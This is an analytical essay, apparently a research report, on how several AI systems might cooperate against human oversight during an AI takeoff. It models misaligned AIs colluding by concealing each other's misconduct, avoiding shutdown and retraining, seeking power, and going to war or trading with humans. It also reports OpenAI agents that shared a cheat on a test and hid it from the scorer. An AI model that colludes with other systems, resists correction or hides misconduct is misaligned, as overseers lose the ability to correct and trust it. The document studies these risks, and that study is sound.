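# How Several AI Systems Might Cooperate to Secure Their Freedom of Action During an AI Takeoff

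## Takeoff, several AI systems and the games they could play

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several capable AI systems may exist during that period, and some may have goals of their own. By working together, such systems might gain freedom of action, the range of outcomes each will be able to bring about later. People can narrow that range by retraining a system or switching it off. What the systems could gain by cooperating, and whether they would do it, are mostly questions for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use the same mathematics to study firms that fix prices, and political scientists use it to study states that arm against each other.

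### How fast, and how many

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, gives his three categories of takeoff: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Recent forecasters tend to define the start and end of a takeoff by what AI can do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure it from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which takes one year in the scenario they were grading. The length of a takeoff matters for cooperation because a takeoff of days leaves time for perhaps one decision, while over several years AI systems could deal with each other many times and people could intervene.

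Some acceleration is already under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that AI progress at the developer Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People who follow the question closely disagree about whether the speed-up will feed on itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave such a self-reinforcing loop a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50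 percent.

A takeoff is unipolar if one AI system ends up dominant, and multipolar if several of comparable strength coexist. Head starts have a lot to do with which of these happens. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work this out in a simple model of two AI systems, where the leader tries to disable its rival for good and the rival tries to get a defence ready in time. Let L be the rival's lag, A the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time it takes to set up a defence. The outcome is unipolar exactly when

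A < L + D.

If the lag between the two systems is 10 days, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 5, the defence is ready on day 15 and both systems survive. If the lag is 16 days, the attack finishes first. The time each system needs to become capable of attack or defence doesn't affect the result, because the model makes it equal for both. In one illustration, someone who expects lags of months, and attacks and defences that take days, gets at least a 92 percent chance of a unipolar outcome.

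The model assumes that the two systems cannot bargain. If they could, the leader could also offer its rival a share, and the rival might accept.

The same gap affects their view of safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people are safer in a multipolar world. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single system wins, people have a 10 percent chance of surviving on good terms. In a large population, about one system in ten would be friendly, and people could hold some influence as members of a coalition, a group of players who act together and share what they gain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein stress the danger of long wars between AI systems, with people as the casualties. But their argument also depends on the other nine in ten systems staying divided, and AI systems could instead keep peace among themselves through a coalition that excludes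 people.

Systems like those nine are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of the humans they should serve. Misalignment comes in degrees. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) writes an AI's payoff as (1 − α) times its own goal output plus α times the human payoff, so that α = 1 is perfect alignment and α = 0 is complete indifference to people. Saying that an AI has goals does not imply here that it has an inner life. Mohseni uses "preferences" as a summary of what AI systems reliably do, and the games below assume nothing more.

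It is less obvious what counts as one system, since software is easy to copy. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which billions of copies of superhuman AIs take control of internet infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. If all the copies pursue one goal, game theory can treat them as a single player. Copies that follow conflicting instructions from different users are separate players, however similar they are inside.

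### The prisoner's dilemma

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome serves that player's goals. A strategy is dominant if it gives its player the highest payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

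Suppose two misaligned systems, A and B, each hold evidence against the other. Each can keep quiet, which counts as cooperating with the other system, or report it to the people in charge, which counts as defecting. A system that reports a quiet partner earns trust and more room to act, worth 5, while people shut the partner down, worth 0. If both keep quiet, both keep the freedom they have, worth 3. If both report, both come under tight supervision, worth 1. A's payoff stands first in each cell:

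| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. Reporting is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both report and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept quiet. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The exact numbers matter little. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses 4 where this table has 5, and the argument still holds.

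Players can fall into a trap like this without being badly misaligned. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent cares about the overall quality, as people do, but also gets a bonus for supplying the lower quality of the two, or half the bonus if they tie. If quality runs from 0 to 7 and the bonus is 4, each agent gets 9 when both supply 7, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Once both are at 6, either agent gains by dropping to 5, and the same incentive continues all the way down. The only Nash equilibrium is quality 0 from both agents, for a payoff of 2 each. The collapse still happens if more quality levels are added to make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the quality at stake, so aligning each agent almost perfectly does not ensure a good joint outcome.

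### The stag hunt

If people distrust the informer as well, reporting a quiet partner might earn only 2, with the other payoffs in the table unchanged. Reporting would still be the better reply to a partner that reports (1 against 0), but keeping quiet would become the better reply to a partner that keeps quiet (3 against 2). The game would then have two Nash equilibria, one where both systems keep quiet and one where both report, and neither strategy would be dominant.

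Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to turn up for the stag, neither has a reason to go after hares, so cooperation is stable. A hunter who doubts that the other will turn up will hunt hares instead. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 1/2.

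Much therefore depends on which of the two games misaligned systems would be in, and people can partly influence that. Raising the reward for reporting a quiet partner above 3 turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. In settings where people hope for cooperation, they would want the reverse. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that models AI safety situations as classic games, gives two examples, matching races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

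Repetition can also turn one game into the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Go back to the original payoffs and let each round count γ times as much as the round before it, with γ below 1. Two grim-trigger players get 3 every round. A player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which averages out, with those weights, at 5(1 − γ) + γ. Cooperation holds as long as this is no more than 3, that is, when γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9 the averages are:

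- 3 each if both play grim trigger
- 1.4 for constant defection against grim trigger, and 0.9 for grim trigger against constant defection
- 1 each if both always defect

That game is a stag hunt in which cooperating requires little trust. Grim trigger is the better choice if a player thinks the other is more than about 6 percent likely to play it too.

A takeoff may not offer many rounds, though. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as nuclear war, are never repeated. A move that leaves the other side unable to retaliate is in effect the last round, so the temptation of the 5 returns in full. If both players know which round is last, neither has any future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and by the same logic cooperation unravels back to the first round. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Language-model agents repeatedly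 chose between attacking and doing nothing, and every observed game with a finite horizon ended in conflict.

### Failed cooperation and unwanted cooperation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI agents go wrong according to whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' goals overlap.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it. In an experiment for the report, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

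Conflict, in their usage, is any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with one outcome when another available outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. War usually fits this definition, as do overfishing a lake and mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 but both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

Collusion here means cooperation among AI systems that benefits them, or serves their tasks, against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Hammond and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, which includes pricing software whose owners may be happy with the result. Their main example is the pricing software used by German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Researchers found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two sellers and by 9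 percent across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the margins and nobody observed the algorithms making a deal, but software that adjusts prices to its rivals' prices can collude without one.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the systems' goals, and more capable systems may do more damage.

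Whether cooperation is good depends partly on how it affects people outside the group. When two petrol stations stop undercutting each other, they escape a prisoner's dilemma, but drivers pay more for petrol. In the table above, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the players' total payoff from 2 to 6. If people outside the game lose more than 4 in the same units, the world as a whole is worse off. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who want AI agents to cooperate, acknowledge that the same research questions can be useful to someone who wants to prevent cooperation. Many AI safety proposals depend on preventing it, because they have one AI check, attack or argue against another. Hammond and colleagues warn that such schemes may fail if the two AIs collude. An AI trained to reach agreements and judge its partners well for good purposes has probably learned most of the skills it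 would need to collude.

The equilibria in this section are mathematical results that hold for any players that fit the assumptions. Whether AI systems in a takeoff would fit them is still a theoretical question, and the theory has gaps. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single AI's choice whether to confront humans and leaves the case of several AIs to later work. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, but researchers have observed some of the ingredients. Mohseni cites several studies of AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend, and language models have cooperated and fought in laboratory games. Researchers have also seen collusion outside such games. In July 2026, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra recounted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a group of OpenAI agents shared a way to cheat on a hacking test and then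 spent five days working out how to hide it from the scorer.

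## What freedom of action means and why an agent might want it

Decision theory can define freedom of action precisely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's future as a tree in which some branchings are the agent's choices and others are chance events. Each complete plan for making those choices yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. One position gives an agent more freedom of action than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and at least one more. Tarsney calls this "power". The comparison doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so a system that can either finish a job or hand it over has more freedom than one that must hand it over, even if the first would hand it over anyway.

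Survival normally helps an agent keep its freedom of action, since an agent that no longer exists cannot choose anything. But a system that people keep running in a sealed box, unable to affect anything outside, survives with almost no freedom of action. An agent may also risk its survival to get more choices. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Because most of the available plans start with a round of roulette, an agent with random desires that picks one plan at the outset and sticks to it will probably play.

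Resources such as money, energy and computing power increase an agent's freedom of action only as far as the agent can use them. Control over others can also increase it, though an agent may gain options without taking any from anyone else. Autonomy is narrower than freedom of action because it excludes whatever depends on another party's permission. An AI agent with a company's passwords can do a great deal, but it has little autonomy if the company can cancel them.

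### The economics of options

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility finds every menu at least as good as any smaller menu taken from it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. This makes sense if people are unsure what they will want. As the economist Sadowski writes Kreps's result, the value of a menu A is

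V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) · max uₛ(x),

where s runs over the possible future tastes, μ(s) is the weight on each taste, and the maximum is over the items x in A. Suppose two tastes are equally likely. Under the first, item a is worth 10 and item b is worth 0, and under the second it is the other way round. A menu with only a is worth 5 on average, as is a menu with only b, but a menu with both is worth 10. The extra 5 is option value. It disappears if the person already knows which taste they will have.

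An agent whose goal never changes can have the same preference, because it may not know which tool will serve that goal. In that case, s can stand for the circumstances that determine which tool works, just as it can stand for tastes.

Kreps's formula needs a list of possible tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus without one, using three axioms:

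- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of options. The menus {a} and {b} tie by the first axiom, so {a, c} and {b, c} tie by the third. Repeated swaps like this show that all menus of the same size tie. The second and third axioms then put every larger menu above every smaller one.

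Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn and traced the result mainly to the first. If the axioms require only that an extra option never makes a menu worse, the ranking either counts options or treats all menus as equal. If they also allow the removal of a shared option to change a comparison, the only other possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. The first axiom still removes all information about quality, because it ranks a menu holding only the best option equal to one holding only the worst.

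Counting also depends on how finely one divides the options. An AI system that may send a report in any of 50 fonts has 50 options, and one that may accept or refuse retraining has two, but it would be odd to call the first system 25 times as free. The inclusion test at the start of this section avoids that mistake but leaves most pairs of menus unranked.

### Empowerment and causal entropic forces

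Empowerment is a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) sets out, it is the capacity of a channel from an agent's next n actions to the state at the end of them. The idea comes from the theory of communication. Treat the action sequence as a message and the later state as the signal that arrives. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the state S reveals about the actions A, and empowerment is the highest value that any way of choosing actions can give it:

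empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions for A.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent with perfect control over which of N distinguishable states comes about has log₂ N bits of empowerment. An agent that can choose among four states therefore has 2 bits. If the agent's actions make no difference, its empowerment is 0, however many states could occur by chance.

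Empowerment corrects one fault of counting actions, because duplicate actions add nothing to it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Picking actions at random gives only about 0.05 nats of mutual information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Empowerment is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which is correct for two distinct alternatives. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment measures what an agent could do and doesn't predict what the agent will do.

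Empowerment still counts two bits of control over a lamp's colour the same as two bits of control over a power grid. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for a sensor that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. This helps, but someone then has to decide which parts matter, so the measure is no longer independent of the agent's goals.

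In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer took an approach from physics. They considered all the paths a system might follow over the next stretch of time τ and calculated the entropy S of those paths, which is higher when the possible futures are more varied. They then imagined a force that pushes the system towards positions with higher path entropy:

F = T ∇S,

where ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest and T sets the strength of the push. In their simulations, such a force moved a particle to the middle of a box, where it had the most room to go anywhere, and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it.

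Path entropy can be high where empowerment is low. If random shocks move an agent around, its possible futures may vary widely even though it can't choose any of them. Empowerment is therefore closer to freedom of action. The simulations also don't explain why an agent would seek varied futures, because Wissner-Gross and Freer built that tendency in.

### POWER, and one end state against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to derive the tendency from ordinary goals. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. Since the goal is unknown, they average over a distribution D of reward functions:

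POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step. Like Kreps's formula, but with goals in place of tastes, it takes the best the agent could do under each goal and then averages. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in any of three end states has a POWER of 3/4.

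Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, one leading to a single end state and the other to a choice of three. The end states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each of the four is equally likely to be the best. The best one is therefore in the larger branch with probability 3/4, and an agent that cares only about where it ends up will take that branch with the same probability, even though it doesn't value options for their own sake.

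The general theorems don't require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls in the smaller branch in 6 of these and in the larger branch in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many of the rearranged goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, provided that the agent can't reach the same states by some other route. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so in many environments most goals favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In their Pac-Man example, the rules of movement are fixed and the scoring is left open, and most reward functions make it better not to run into a ghost straight away.

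A penalty for entering the larger branch quickly weakens the tendency. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the penalty is c, the probability that the larger branch is still the better choice is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. A penalty of 0.25 lowers this to almost exactly one half.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the better choice, either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals and is a detour for the rest. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, and large gains for a minority of goals can raise it.

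### The instrumental convergence argument

These results bear on an older argument. Steve Omohundro made it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. When people use it to predict catastrophe, it has roughly five premises:

1. An agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Certain things, such as survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, technology and resources, would help an agent achieve most final goals in most situations.
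3. Capable agents will therefore probably pursue those things.
4. They will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.
5. Developers can't be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it.

AI systems could cooperate to keep their options open even if much less than this were true. The third premise would have to hold to a moderate degree for some systems, but the fourth could be false.

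In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the step from the second premise to the third, as does Gallow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too long and he might fail. Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

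Gallow then tests the third premise on an agent whose desires are random, with no possible world favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only in richer settings. With three or more acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In simple cases it is likely to keep its desires as they are. It also leans towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, with values drawn independently from one distribution, the first is the best one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times in ten.

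This is the same situation as the fork, and it gives the argument real support. But Gallow thinks it falls well short of predicting catastrophe. A future without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents keep creating decisions for it to make. An act may also be improbable even when a bias favors it. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

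Tarsney offers a partial defence against the critics. His agents also have random goals, but only about final outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose a position that offers every lottery the alternative does, plus others. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might allow, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. This is compatible with Gallow's even odds, because in a one-off choice each act comes with a single lottery and neither includes the other.

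Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and in those cases the prediction can fail. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others with probability 1/3 each. In position Y, it can raise any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers X, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to Y, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers Y, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position offers more power therefore depends on what kind of goals agents tend to have.

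Tarsney expects the argument to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it would have to give up a lot or its prospects were already good. In a multipolar takeoff, no single system may have such a chance, which would make the argument less predictive for each one, though a coalition could have a better chance.

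### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad mainly disputes the fourth premise. He argues that misalignment alone doesn't support it, because a system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but threatens no one. He adds that Turner and colleagues' theorems concern resistance to shutdown. Their further suggestion that optimal agents will gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

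He also tries to show that the argument from counting states undermines itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states where an agent can move about freely, counting sheep, but which it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Either developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's many states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

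I think the second alternative is right, and it weakens the counting argument. Tarsney's inclusion argument for survival is less vulnerable. If an agent's goals concern the outside world, it can stay active but do nothing, and the outside world will turn out roughly as it would if the agent were shut down or in Dreamland. Because it can also act, staying active keeps those outcomes available and adds others, however many states Dreamland contains.

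Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals may have little to do with the goals an agent actually has. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of his values favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't mean he helps her by luck. Training, like upbringing, makes some values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it is hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney also leaves the matter open, and says that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be enough to worry about.

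This part of the argument is empirical rather than mathematical. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused when asked to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and he takes this as evidence that language models understand human values. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do while pursuing a task. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 hid their cheating on a much more ordinary task, but their behaviour doesn't show that AI systems have anything like random goals.

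Preserving goals is separate from preserving freedom of action, because retraining can change an AI system's goals without reducing its options. The system would then use those options to pursue its new goals instead of its earlier ones. Gallow finds some bias towards keeping one's desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

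### Several agents

Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on how the agents can affect each other's choices. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, share a server with two on-off settings. If A controls both, it can bring about four states and has 2 bits of empowerment, while B has none. If each controls one setting, each has 1 bit. If B can also reset A's setting afterwards and always does, A has 0 bits. With a second identical server, A and B could have 2 bits each, so both can gain when the total grows. Both may also gain from sharing information, since a system that gives away a copy keeps its own. But the giver may lose if the other system uses the copy to block it.

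An agent can also reduce someone's options without aiming to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) models an AI assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same space. The assistant can lower the bystander's empowerment by helping the user, even when neither person changes their behaviour in response. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents acted as adversaries when they minimised a human's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. They also say that nobody yet formally understands when agents that seek POWER for themselves will tend to take it from others.

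Tarsney gives an example in which nobody loses anything. Some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, one of them could be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. In this report's terms, each friend has complete freedom of action over the order but no autonomy while the others defer. An AI system is in much the same position for as long as its developers approve whatever it asks for.

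## Conflict or trade between humans and AI systems

Developers will not approve everything an AI system might ask for, especially if its goals conflict with theirs. The system could then try to take what it needs or trade for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, who worked with Kirk-Giannini on head starts, use game theory to compare these options. They argue that current law pushes humans and misaligned AI systems towards war, and that giving AI systems a few of the rights companies have could push both sides towards trade. Their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", so it leaves out interactions between AI systems.

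### The game under present law

The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and courts and police will back the owner.

Each player can attack or ignore the other. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good. For people, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it includes anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacks are all-or-nothing because a limited one invites retaliation. An AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down would still face everyone else. In their payoff table, with the humans' payoff first, the two sides are in the same position:

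| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are 1,000 times those in the earlier game between two informers, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides and mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium.

The ranking of the payoffs rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other reasonable payoffs would give a stag hunt or a game of chicken, in which each side would rather back down than fight. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of these games to escape. The model shows how war could be the default, but that result depends heavily on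 the choice of payoffs.

Salib and Goldstein apply the model only to AI systems of "moderate power", because they think law can make little difference outside that range. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, and Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4 in that group. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from it. A moderate system has some chance of escaping human control but also some risk of losing a war. Moderate systems are roughly as capable as people, with a wide margin either way, but the category depends on bargaining position, so even a superintelligent system would count as moderate if it still had something to lose from war or to gain from trade.

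### Whether people would attack

An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. Software companies retire inferior versions all the time, and Salib and Goldstein expect AI companies to do the same with misaligned systems. If a system resisted, the government would probably side with the company. They add that the company would benefit from the shutdown, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation.

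This last point makes an attack more likely, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that treats humanity as one player. A single player would consider all the harm retaliation would cause and might leave the AI alone. People may also fail to notice that a system is misaligned, or prefer to keep a useful but imperfect system running.

Suppose considerations like these reduce the humans' payoff for attacking a peaceful AI from 5,000 to 2,500. The humans would then prefer to leave a peaceful AI alone. But the AI would still do better by attacking, whatever the humans did, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. Peace becomes an equilibrium only if the AI's payoff for a surprise attack also falls to 3,000 or less.

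Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Protecting it from the worst treatment might help a little. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that would ban deleting AI systems or changing their goals but still let people make them work. If people exploit an obedient AI, its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

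That equilibrium is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, no division would work, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because people lose whatever the law gives the AI.

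### Many small trades

To avoid conflict between people and AI systems, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, which are small enough for courts to enforce. A contract never to attack wouldn't work, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. Under an ordinary contract, an AI could design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need the right to own property, since otherwise its owner could seize whatever it earned, and the right to sue, since otherwise people could get better terms by threatening to damage it.

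A single sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too, because a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. If the cheated party can sue, the payoffs change:

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the deal** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **Only one keeps it** | 0 for that one, 5 for the other | 2 each |
| **Neither keeps it** | 1 each | 1 each |

With contracts, keeping the deal is the better choice whatever the other side does. One sale is worth very little compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the original game with this one:

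| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The calculation gives a sale in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean that more sales were needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so no number of sales would be enough. A small chance in each round that trade will end, perhaps because people repeal the rights, has the same effect as discounting. But a round could be a single small purchase, and if the two sides made thousands of purchases a day, γ could be very close to 1.

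In the model, an attacker also ends with the same total payoff however long the two sides have traded. Salib and Goldstein's proof uses a three-round example in which each side gains 4 from each round of trade and a surprise attack brings the attacker's total to 10. After two rounds of trade each side has 8, so attacking in the last round adds 2, while trading adds 4. But if the attacker kept its 8 and gained another 10, it would finish with 18, compared with 12 from trading. Cooperation would then unravel backward from the last round, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

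An open-ended series of trades has no last round, but the prize for attacking may still grow. At γ = 0.9995, all future trade is worth 6,000. Suppose an attacker could seize the 3 its partner had earned in each earlier round, on top of the 5,000. After 334 rounds, attacking would be worth more than trading forever. Peace could still hold, because a growing economy might also make each trade more valuable and a war would destroy part of the prize. That would depend on whether the prize or the value of trade grew faster, which the model doesn't cover.

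Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let V be the total value of trade to each side and p the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice when

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

Each side would have to be 99.9 percent sure of the other at V = 5,001, but only about 17 percent sure at V = 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect V to become very large. They also suggest granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak. People would then be giving up profits they could take, which would be good evidence that they meant to keep trading.

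The evidence cited for a link between trade and peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people, but in none of these cases could one side expect to replace the other's labour with cheap copies of itself.

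### Whether human labour would stay worth buying

People would probably remain better than AI systems at some jobs for a while, particularly those that involve handling physical objects. Salib and Goldstein expect this absolute advantage to disappear eventually. AI systems could also buy resources that they valued more than people did, but that trade would end once they had bought them. In the long run, the argument depends on comparative advantage, which one side has in a job when it gives up less than the other by doing it.

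In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

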